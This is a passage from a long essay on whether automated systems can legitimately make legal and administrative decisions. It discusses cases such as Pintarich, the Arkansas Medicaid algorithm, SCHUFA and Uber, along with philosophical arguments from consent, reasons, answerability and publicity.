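Pintarich lost in 2017 and again on appeal, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. They agreed with Pintarich about the natural reading of the letter, but held that there was no decision because nobody in the tax office had reached the conclusion it expressed.

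Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a decision usually has both elements, but he thought the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how governments now make decisions, sometimes with no human mental input. He thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if officials could choose to send a computer-generated letter in the form of a decision and later deny that it was ever one.

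The majority's test has odd results for the housing claimant. If no caseworker reached a conclusion about her, the agency has made no decision and presumably still owes her the money, just as it would after a software fault. But she may be unable to appeal, because appeals usually require a decision. And if the software had sent her a letter confirming her benefit, she couldn't safely have relied on it. Kerr's approach holds the agency to its letters, which seems fairer to recipients, though the public would pay for some clerical mistakes. Pintarich's letter came from a template rather than an assessment tool, and no clause like section 495A applied. Such a clause removes the problem by making the output the Minister's decision, regardless of what anyone had in mind.

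Australia has been working on a more general answer since the Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. A royal commission recommended reform in 2023, and from November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a common legal framework for automated government decisions. A narrower change is already law and will require organisations under the Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make wholly or partly by computer program. Justice Perry had observed in her speech *iDecide* that ordinary people and their advisers may not know that automated systems are involved in decisions about them. The new duty should help with that, but it won't help a court determine whether an output counts as a decision.

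A government can also announce that a tool has authority without legally giving it any. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the state's online services portal, as a minister that would take over decisions on public tenders. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running a "virtual minister", but it did not appoint Diella to any office. It could hardly have done so, because under Albania's constitution only somebody eligible to sit in parliament can become a minister. If a bidder lost a tender on Diella's assessment, the authority for that result would therefore have to come from procurement law rather than from Diella's title.

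### Consent and the AI arbitrator

Private parties can create powers that no statute mentions. If you freely agree to let someone decide a matter, their power over you is in a sense your own choice. Stone and Mittelstadt take consent seriously as a basis for automated decisions, but they require it to be informed and voluntary, and they find that many systems meet neither condition.

People can't consent to a system they don't know about, and many firms keep theirs private. Stone and Mittelstadt think informed consent arguably also requires knowing what data the system was trained on and how it fits into the office that uses it. Better explanations would help, but some people will never understand such systems well enough to give meaningful consent. Voluntary consent also requires a reasonable alternative. A defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use a risk-assessment tool. A borrower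 can't avoid scoring if every lender uses it, and a school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be valid. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can legitimate low-stakes systems at best. By their standard, a housing claimant hasn't consented to automated checks if she ticks the box because she can't pay the rent otherwise.

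Arbitration between businesses is a much better setting for consent. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, opened its AI arbitrator to cases in November 2025. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles only construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone. Both parties must opt in; otherwise the case goes through the ordinary process.

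The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the procedure. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, the program summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The program then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if needed and issues the final award. The parties see neither the program's analysis of the issues nor its draft. By the association's own early figures, cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less.

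So despite the name, the parties have appointed a human arbitrator who decides the case using a program's draft. The award binds them because the arbitrator issues it.

US law is unclear on whether parties to a dispute could agree to a ruling by a program alone. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor Amy Schmitz points out that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. That might cover an agreement to accept a machine's ruling, but she considers it questionable whether a court would enforce an award that no human had approved. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first US case to raise a related issue, a claimant accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December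 2025, without resolving the issue. A Quebec court has annulled an award for delegation to AI. In January 2026, the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, though David Horton, another law professor, thinks a categorical state ban might conflict with federal law.

The association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government. Two building firms that choose the tool for a roofing dispute have a real alternative and probably lawyers, but an employee often has to accept an arbitration clause to get the job. If that clause also named an AI arbitrator, it would have the same legal form as the firms' agreement but involve much less consent.

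### Why a valid law may not be enough

The claimant can't refuse a statute, so the state needs a justification other than her consent for binding her to it. A law can be valid and still give power to someone with no moral right to it. Stone and Mittelstadt consider two ways to justify power without individual consent and are more hopeful about one than the other.

Public reason is John Rawls's idea that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. The justification for that power must rest on ideas that people of different faiths and philosophies share, such as equal rights and the rule of law. Reuben Binns proposes that people who make automated decisions justify them this way. Stone and Mittelstadt object that Rawls designed the test for a society's most basic rules, where agreement is easiest. Tools raise much more detailed questions.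 If software predicts reoffending, somebody has to weigh the people it would wrongly keep in jail against the crimes of those it would wrongly release. Reasonable people can accept all of these shared ideas and still disagree about how to weigh these errors. Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions, for systems that have become part of society's basic structure and for groups, such as a single profession, whose members already share enough beliefs.

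Democratic authorisation doesn't need agreement. It assumes that living together always limits people's freedom, and that the real objection is to some people having power over others. If everyone has equal influence over who gets power and within what limits, that objection is much weaker. Direct votes on software would be unworkable, so Stone and Mittelstadt rely on representatives who campaign on clear policies, face regular elections and answer to appeals. Those representatives wouldn't need to understand the code. Parliaments decide who may sell insurance and under what rules without setting individual premiums, and they could treat automated decisions similarly.

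Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree because rich citizens have more influence than poor ones in every actual democracy. They also accept that a democratic choice may be less accurate or efficient than an expert's, and they think legitimate power requires accepting that loss. Anyone moved by the 100 extra mistakes that the caseworkers make will consider the loss large.

Section 2 of the UK Act does fairly well by this standard. An elected Parliament passed it and later ones extended it. But Parliament authorised "a computer" in 1998 without limiting what the computer may assess. Those words cover both a program that works out a pension from fixed rules and one that infers fraud from patterns in old cases. Voters who were content with the pension program may have had no view about the fraud program. A law that named the kind of decision, set limits on the tool and made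 somebody answerable to Parliament for the threshold would give the agency a much stronger claim.

Law can also affect whether people accept a system. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of perceived legitimacy. He doesn't think law can manufacture trust, but it can place rule-making in institutions people already recognise, require reasons they can follow, and give them a way to challenge the result.

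### Delegation and expertise

Under an old legal maxim, a delegate may not delegate. If Parliament gives a power to an agency, the agency can't pass it to a contractor unless the law allows that. The statutes from Britain and Australia are meant to give that permission. Without such a statute, an agency that buys a tool and follows its output may have handed over a power it was supposed to use itself.

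Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, take this objection further. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. People usually defend letting agencies exercise so much of it by arguing that the modern world is too complicated for Congress to manage alone. Agencies can build expertise, adapt to change and fit their decisions to individual cases. Calo and Citron argue that an agency undermines the case for its existence when it passes its work to software that its staff don't understand.

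Their main example is home care in Arkansas under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Nurses used to interview disabled residents, complete a 286-question survey and set the hours of care, up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into categories. A non-profit coalition licensed the algorithm to the state, and a software vendor implemented it. The algorithm recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, and gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as someone with quadriplegia alone. Nearly half of the recipients were worse off. The residents who sued had lost 43% of their care on average, and some people spent hours without access to food or a toilet.

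Officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked. When the residents' lawyer asked the algorithm's author, Brant Fries, to check one plaintiff's case by hand in court, Fries found a mistake that the agency had missed. A federal judge barred the agency from automating these decisions until it could explain them. A state judge later stopped the system because the agency had not followed the rule-making procedure, and in particular had not told the public that software would replace human decision-makers.

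The state judge's reason fits the view that authority is conferred, since on that view Arkansas never validly adopted the system. In Colorado, benefits software ended the Medicaid cover of breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. A defender of the view can say that the programmers there also had no power to invent the limits. But Calo and Citron's point holds even if an agency follows every procedure, because the agency could still have nobody who understands its decisions.

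Cary Coglianese and David Lehr defended machine learning in government in 2017, and Calo and Citron summarise their reply to the worry about delegation. Congress may delegate power to an agency if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Machine learning needs an objective function, a precisely stated quantity for the software to maximise or minimise, so Coglianese and Lehr reason that there will always be a guiding principle. They also argue that an algorithm has no self-interest, so it would not use public power for itself as private parties might.

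Calo and Citron doubt that an objective function resembles an intelligible principle. When Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", the agency's officials had to work out what unfairness means, which a program that minimises its errors on past cases does not have to do. Calo and Citron also accuse Coglianese and Lehr of confusing the legal test for delegation with the reasons for allowing it. The reply about self-interest seems incomplete too. Even if software has no interests, its vendor does, and in Arkansas the officials who might have overseen the vendor couldn't explain the system.

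Still, the Arkansas evidence doesn't show that an agency must lose expertise when it automates. Calo and Citron acknowledge that their examples come mostly from the states, while their constitutional argument is about federal agencies. They also cite a survey of federal agencies in which 53% of the AI applications were built in-house. An agency whose own staff built and tested its fraud tool, and could explain the 0.7 to the claimant, might have more expertise than it did before. Calo and Citron wouldn't object to that, since they want agencies to adopt technology that strengthens the reasons for having agencies. They also ask why a Congress that favours automation wouldn't contract with the software companies itself. On the conferral view, Congress perhaps could, within constitutional limits, but its members would then have to vote openly for the software and defend it to the people whose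 care it cut.

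## The view that some decisions need a human decision-maker

Some philosophers and lawyers think a person must make at least certain decisions. They would object to a fraud tool making them even if it were accurate and a legislature had openly voted for it, listed the decisions it may make and set the threshold. Those conditions would satisfy people who think accuracy is enough, and also people who think authority comes from law. Some of the objectors argue that a decision has to rest on reasons that only a person can act on, others that somebody has to answer for it, and others that the public has to be able to check it. These arguments cover different decisions, and the last doesn't strictly require a human decision-maker.

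### Deciding for reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi concedes more than most critics do, assuming that a future AI judge could write exactly what a good human judge would have written, including the reasons. He objects that those reasons would not be what produced the ruling.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes the case with two imaginary judges. A Martian knows where every particle in the universe is, and so can predict the ink that a human judge would have put on the page. A "syntax monster" makes the same prediction from patterns in earlier texts. Each rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can truthfully cite only the arrangement of particles, and the monster can cite only how regularly certain words follow others. Both answers explain the ruling, but neither is even an attempt to show that Tom ought to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and walk away.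 He argues that AI judges are in the same position, because they produce their output from correlations. Their decisions would have no rationale, and a valid legal decision needs the right rationale as well as the right result.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets a low standard. The rationale can be a bad one, and an official who refuses a claim simply because a rule requires it still meets the standard, so he isn't comparing machines with ideal judges. But older software can do what this official does, for example by refusing every claimant with savings above a fixed limit. If applying a rule mechanically is good enough for the official, it is hard to see why it isn't good enough for the program. Ebrahimi Afrouzi restricts his argument to systems that work from data, yet he also counts automated payment orders among its targets.

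Volokh would reply that a persuasive written opinion is enough, however the judge reached the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that many cases have no single right outcome before they are decided. When two results are equally defensible, a good argument for one doesn't explain why the loser should accept it. The loser should accept the result partly because it came from a process that weighed reasons. A human judge could supply the missing rationale by deciding each case afresh, but that would make the AI unnecessary.

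Current language models make his argument harder to sustain. Many write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the later words depend on the earlier ones, so the written reasoning is at least part of what produces the answer. In Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, GPT-5 followed the law more often than the judges did. If responding to reasons means changing the decision when the legally relevant facts change and keeping it when irrelevant ones do, GPT-5 did this better than the judges, at least in that case.

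Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that technical progress only makes a system better at predicting what people will regard as correct. This fairly describes his own example, software that flags the posts a human moderator would flag. It fits less well when developers also train a model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where the aim is not to match human opinion.

His defence of human judges also relies on a disputed assumption. Some critics say that a judge's reasoning is only brain activity, which is no more normative than statistics. He replies that justification happens at the level of conscious reasoning, which cannot be reduced to the activity of neurons. He thinks an algorithm has no comparable level. This assumes that a model's written steps could not amount to one, which is exactly what the two sides dispute.

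This doesn't show that current models do decide for reasons. A model can write out plausible steps but reach its answer in some other way. Researchers can test for this by altering a step or planting an irrelevant cue, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the written reasoning mentions the cue. In the Polish exam, models relied on a provision that doesn't exist, which is a reason not to take stated grounds on trust. The claim that no AI could ever decide for reasons still looks too strong, but it is fair to demand that the stated reasons be the real ones. A court that used a model would have to be able to check that they were.

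Tasioulas makes a similar demand in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* and gives an example of a tool that fails to meet it. A system trained to tell wolves from huskies in pictures turned out to be relying on whether there was snow. It may still have been right most of the time. A fraud tool could also be right most of the time by relying on the time of day, if fraudulent claims tend to arrive at night, but a claimant who works night shifts would have good reason to complain.

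The argument from reasons applies to fewer decisions than it first appears to. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that correlations are good enough for some matters of fact. An economist's forecast already rests on them, so a machine could replace it without loss. He also accepts breathalysers and traffic lights, because the law makes the demand and the device is only part of that demand. If a statute makes a score of 0.6 enough to suspend a payment, the fraud tool resembles a breathalyser. The comparison is imperfect because drink-driving law forbids what a breathalyser measures, whereas no law forbids having a high fraud score. Even so, the argument from reasons is strongest on questions of law and judgement, such as whether a claimant's illness excuses a late form.

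### Human reasons that nobody can see

Judges may also decide for reasons other than those they give. In the war crimes experiment, federal judges were swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which they could not properly have cited as a ground. Juries give no reasons at all, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi finds their example troubling for his argument. He sketches several replies but doubts that they fully succeed, and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

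He answers that the general complaint proves too much. If human judges also lack a rationale, the courts are in trouble, and replacing one defective decision-maker with another would not solve the problem. But if neither the judge nor the machine meets the standard, the standard gives us no reason to prefer the judge, and we might as well choose on accuracy and cost.

Tasioulas has a better reply. Human judges often fall short, but they can decide for reasons and answer for their decisions, so it makes sense to hope that they will. He also thinks our shared human nature helps us interpret one another. The possibility of a conscientious official won't console a claimant whose own caseworker was lazy, but it matters to the people who run the agency, because they can train, reprimand or replace that caseworker.

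### Somebody to answer

A decision-maker is answerable if the affected person can demand reasons from them and they can be held to account for those reasons. This is a separate requirement from having reasons. Tasioulas imagines a program that actually reaches its ruling through the legal justification it gives, and says it would still lack answerability.

Tasioulas considers only machines that would replace appeal judges, who apply the law to settled facts. The rule of law requires officials to decide by the law they have announced, and he thinks the main purpose of this requirement is to respect people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. A human judge has the same capacity. She can commit herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it, and to a particular ruling as what the law requires, so she can take responsibility for that ruling. A program can't stand back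 and consider whether to commit itself to anything. He thinks a litigant who loses, and is still convinced that the judge was wrong, can nevertheless value the judge's responsibility for the ruling.

He illustrates the difference with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor learns by trial and error, prescribes without explanation and hurries to the next patient. The free doctor questions the patient, explains the illness and treats only with consent. Even if both prescribed the same treatment, the free doctor's patient would have taken part in the cure.

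Stephen Darwall's work on authority helps to explain why a person has to be involved. If someone is standing on your foot, you could tell him that it hurts, which is a reason to move that any bystander could also give. Or you could demand that he move because it is your foot. For Darwall, this demand presupposes that you have the standing to make it and that he can answer you, perhaps by asking what right you have or offering an excuse. Each of you treats the other as accountable in this exchange, and nobody can have such an exchange with an alarm clock, another of Darwall's examples.

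An obvious reply is that when a benefits agency's program orders a claimant to repay last year's benefit, the agency is making the demand, and she can write to the agency. Tasioulas takes this reply seriously, since people chose the system, its design and its training data, but he thinks their responsibility differs in kind from a judge's. The people who adopted the program answer in a diffuse way to everyone it affects, whereas a judge takes responsibility for one decision and answers to the person it concerns. That seems right, though it leaves open how much a judge's personal responsibility is worth when something has gone wrong.

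The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even though they know the judge might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would rather have the algorithm. Tasioulas sides with the offenders, or at least sees some wisdom in their preference.

Tasioulas also gives an example that favors automated decisions. A study of US asylum cases, which courts had assigned at random, found that one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. An applicant assigned to the stricter judge has a human who answers for the decision, but would surely prefer a consistent program. Tasioulas says that answerability has to be weighed against consistency and efficiency in each setting, so his argument gives a reason to keep human judges but doesn't rule out machines.

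The reason for requiring a human decision-maker is strongest when a decision blames someone or orders them to do something, as with a criminal verdict or a demand for repayment. It is weak when the agency is only calculating a pension. The stopped housing payment falls in between, because the agency is in effect accusing the claimant of fraud, and people usually want to know who is accusing them.

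### Power that the public can check

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from the public rather than from the person a decision goes against. He imagines a state that uses its power well but whose citizens can never find out whether it follows proper procedures or has the right to rule, and he thinks its power could not be legitimate. Citizens can't hold officials to rules if they can't tell whether the officials follow them. He also thinks citizens do not have an equal relationship with those in power if they can't tell whether they are being treated as equals.

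He derives a publicity requirement from this. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine that the powerful are using their power properly and with authorisation. This requires explanations, which the powerful owe mainly to the political community as a whole. They don't have to explain every decision, as long as they could if asked, and sometimes explaining the whole system is enough.

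Lazar wants the explanation to cover not only the code but also which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, and who authorised each step. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an explanation revealed that the program was averaging people's income, a rule it should not have applied. Lazar also wants to know whether the result is robust. If moving one bank transfer by a day would cut the claimant's score from 0.7 to 0.4, the agency has a problem even if 0.7 was right.

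A common objection is that patients willingly take drugs that work for unknown reasons. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients can trust, and a shared interest in the patient's recovery. Governments and companies that use predictive tools often lack all three. The benefits agency, for example, saves money whenever it stops a payment.

Another objection is that a fraud tool stops working once fraudsters know how it works. Lazar would let the agency explain the tool in confidence to elected representatives. This is sensible, but it shows that his requirement guarantees the claimant little. A parliamentary committee could examine the tool thoroughly and approve it while she still did not know why her rent money had stopped. She would need some other protection, such as a right to be heard.

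Lazar also has the best answer to the complaint that human reasons are hidden. An official can show what procedure he followed, what evidence he used and who gave him the power, without anyone having to inspect his private motives. But an agency that uses a tool could show the same things, and Lazar thinks current technology allows this. So the publicity argument rules out only secret tools and tools that nobody can explain adequately. It also applies to more decisions than the other arguments do, because it covers any significant use of power over people, even in routine cases.

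French law has a similar limit. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, reviewed a data protection law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) and allowed public authorities to base some individual decisions on an algorithm alone. But the authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person concerned, in detail and in terms she can understand, how it applied the algorithm to her case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore can't be the sole basis for such a decision.

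The ruling does not ban all machine learning. A fraud model that learned from old cases and stays fixed until staff approve an update doesn't seem to revise its own rules in the sense the ruling forbids, although the agency would still have to be able to explain it. The Conseil constitutionnel is stricter than Lazar in one respect, because it requires an explanation to the individual, and a briefing to parliament would not be enough.

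### A reserved core of decisions

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) give the most categorical recent version of this view in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. They describe a "non-delegable core" of decisions that a government may never leave to an algorithm. The core includes any decision that determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or calls for moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person must take part in making these decisions, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards doesn't count.

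Engin and colleagues argue that some decisions need a human decision-maker because no algorithm can bear accountability, however good its output. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gave a different reason in the 1970s, arguing that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Someone could answer him by building a wiser computer, but that would not resolve the problem of accountability. Engin and colleagues think better tools even make matters worse, because the better a tool performs, the harder it is to second-guess and the stronger the pressure to defer to it.

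One objection to this view is that people wrote the rules the algorithm follows, so its decisions are already human decisions. Proponents answer that core decisions are precisely those for which no rule written beforehand is adequate. This is plausible when officials must decide whether a child is safe with her parents. It is much less plausible when they must decide whether someone is old enough to vote, which concerns a fundamental right but depends on a date of birth. The answer seems to support one of the four criteria for core decisions and to offer little support for the other three.

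They also concede that a well-designed system can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. But they say these gains improve what the system does and don't settle who is accountable for it. The concession is a large one, because someone with a simple case might reasonably prefer a decision she can easily check and overturn to one that an identifiable official made badly.

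The boundary of the core is also unclear. Engin and colleagues leave its details in fields such as welfare and immigration to later work, though they list a single welfare determination among the decisions that their criteria typically govern. If that means every welfare determination, a caseworker would have to take part each time a pension rises by the percentage fixed in law, which would take a lot of time and protect nobody. It is easier to defend a narrower core of decisions that both do someone serious harm and require judgement, such as removing a child or cutting off a household's income on suspicion.

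Some harms come from the combined effect of many decisions. Engin and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where removing one post rarely matters much but millions of removals can narrow what the public gets to discuss. They ask for an institution that monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it, rather than a person who decides on each post.

### A right to a better machine

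The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people have a general right to a human decision. He concludes that such a right can't be justified by overall accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the idea that the state should consider each person individually, or wider social harms. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he also worries that the right could block useful reforms. He sees no reason to prefer human errors to machine errors unless the machine errors are harder to remedy, though he accepts that machines may be worse than people at some decisions.

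Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. In the strict statistical sense, a fraud tool is well calibrated if about seven in ten of the claims it scores at 0.7 are fraudulent, and likewise for other scores. A claimant must be entitled to more than this, because if 5% of all claims were fraudulent, a tool that scored every claim at 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Huq also intends the right to cover discrimination, privacy and due process.

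Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* adds an argument against relying on individual appeals to a human reviewer. Suppose software marks 1,000 exams and gets 100 grades wrong. Eighty families appeal, most of them wealthy. The reviewers correct 20 wrong grades but also raise 30 that were right. That leaves 110 wrong grades, and the new mistakes favour the families who knew how to complain. Psyche concludes that review should look at how the tool performs overall and how it could improve.

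This is a good argument against assuming that an appeal to a human always helps, but a less convincing one for having no appeal. Even when a tool is perfectly calibrated, an honest claimant can score 0.7 and need somebody to read the lease that would clear her.

Comparing error rates also assumes that the person and the machine are making the same decision. Solove and Matsumi (2024) disagree, arguing that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be quantified and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. A caseworker might be deciding whether this woman deceived the agency, while the tool estimates how often claims with records like hers turn out to be fraudulent. The tool could be better than the caseworker at making that estimate without being better at deciding whether she deceived the agency.

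Somebody also has to enforce Huq's right. A claimant who thinks the tool is badly calibrated has to persuade a court, which must decide how much error is too much and what the agency must do about it. Huq could in principle allow another machine to review the complaint. Engin and colleagues object that having one algorithm review another lengthens the chain of authorisation without ending it in a person who is responsible. Their objection is persuasive here even for someone who would let software calculate a pension, because if the reviewing machine were also badly calibrated, the claimant would have nobody to complain to.

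## The view that the tool advises and a person decides

Most institutions that use assessment tools would tell the claimant that she already has a person to complain to. They would say that the 0.7 is a piece of evidence, like a bank statement, and that the official appointed by law keeps the power to stop her payment. Britain's benefits department says that it makes no automated decisions, and the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator only drafts awards for a human arbitrator to issue. In France, only a natural person can serve as an arbitrator, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*.

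The idea is familiar from courtrooms. A pathologist who tells a jury when somebody died has epistemic authority, and the jurors would be foolish to ignore her, but only they have the practical authority to decide the verdict. If a tool can advise in the same way, an agency can benefit from its accuracy without having to show that accuracy gives anyone the authority to decide.

### What the arrangement offers

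At its best, this arrangement gets more claims right than the tool or the official would alone. Suppose the tool judges 900 of 1,000 claims correctly, and that in 40 of the other 100, evidence missing from its input would reveal the mistake, such as a letter in a paper file or a fact mentioned in a phone call. A caseworker who follows the score except when he has such evidence could correct those 40 claims and reach 940. He would also respect Raz's point that he shouldn't weigh again the evidence already included in the score.

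The arrangement also leaves existing mandates unchanged. The agency can replace a bad tool without asking Parliament to reassign responsibility for housing benefit, and the firm that sold the tool gains no official say over claims. The claimant can ask the caseworker for his reasons, which partly provides the answerability that Tasioulas wants.

All of this depends on what the caseworker does. If he approves every stop that the tool proposes, the results are the same as if the tool had decided alone, but the agency calls the decisions human. That description also gives the agency a legal advantage, because the main EU and UK data protection rules on automated decisions don't apply when a person is genuinely involved. Courts and regulators therefore have to find out whether the agency's description is true.

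### A credit score that decides

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, and the banks make the loans. After a bank refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, she asked SCHUFA what it held about her. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms but refused, citing trade secrecy, to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. The German data protection authority declined to intervene. OQ went to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

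The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law allows it, or the person has explicitly consented. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The article's wording, a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, might otherwise suggest that a person has to object first.

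SCHUFA argued in its defence that the tool advises and a person decides. It said that it had only supplied a score, and that the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting OQ. In December 2023 the Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press release on the judgment, describes the test as whether clients such as banks give the score a "determining role".

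The Court had two main reasons. One was the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the score counts as a decision because of this factual finding. The other was that SCHUFA's argument would have left a gap in the law. The Court warned, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that people could get round Article 22 if scoring counted only as preparation and the bank's act alone counted as the decision. OQ would have had a right to an explanation only from the bank, which doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

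This is a sensible response when two companies split one decision. SCHUFA assessed the evidence and the bank authorised the refusal, but apparently neither spent much time on the step in between, concluding that this applicant shouldn't get the loan. By the same reasoning, the firm behind the benefits tool could be making automated decisions about claimants, even though it has no mandate over them.

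Oddly, under this test the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. SCHUFA may not know how a particular bank uses its scores. A high rate of refusals also doesn't prove that nobody thought about the applications. If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, the clerk may have looked only at the score, or she may have read all 100 files and found good reasons to refuse 97 of them. The Court didn't have to distinguish these cases, because it relied on the national court's account of how the bank behaved. It also left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law contained a valid exception that would make the scoring lawful.

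The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. The revised article would list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Both changes would make automated decisions easier to justify. But the proposal keeps the word "solely", so a company would still have to know whether a decision counts as solely automated.

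### Meaningful involvement

In the UK, a new version of the rule took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a significant decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but anyone assessing it must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations specifying kinds of case that do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

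The Act also relaxes what follows. Organisations may now make most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved, as long as they provide certain safeguards. These include information about the decision and a chance to contest it. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the safeguards don't extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the result. (He is not the Aziz Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.)

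This law entitles the claimant to ask for a human to intervene if software stops her payment on its own, but not if a caseworker took a meaningful part. That limit is reasonable for human intervention, since she has already had some. It is less reasonable for information about how the tool arrived at 0.7, which she may need whoever approved the stop. She might get that information through an appeal or under another law, but the agency still has a reason to make the caseworker's part sound as meaningful as possible.

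The European data protection authorities' guidelines, revised in 2018, say that a person's involvement in a decision must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who approves two hundred stops in a morning might have the authority, but he can hardly have considered all the relevant data.

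In the largest recent penalty, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 that, according to the regulators, were made without human involvement. A human rights association in France had complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the case went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Uber was also found to have told drivers too little about these decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's notice of the fine, refers to a "complete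 absence of human intervention".

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company disputes part of the factual account. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review, and that it never automated any permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Euronext.

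For the permanent deactivations, the appeal may depend on evidence about what Uber's staff did. If they did review those accounts, the court would have to consider whether the review was meaningful, which is harder than establishing that nobody looked at all. The temporary suspensions are a better guide to the claimant's case. A driver can't earn money through the app while his account is blocked, and the claimant can't pay her rent while the agency investigates the 0.7. In both cases the harm comes before anyone has decided whether there was a fraud.

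### A risk score at sentencing

In the American case *State v. Loomis*, a judge made the decision, and the dispute was about how much a score could contribute to it. Police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from Northpointe's risk tool, COMPAS, which put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

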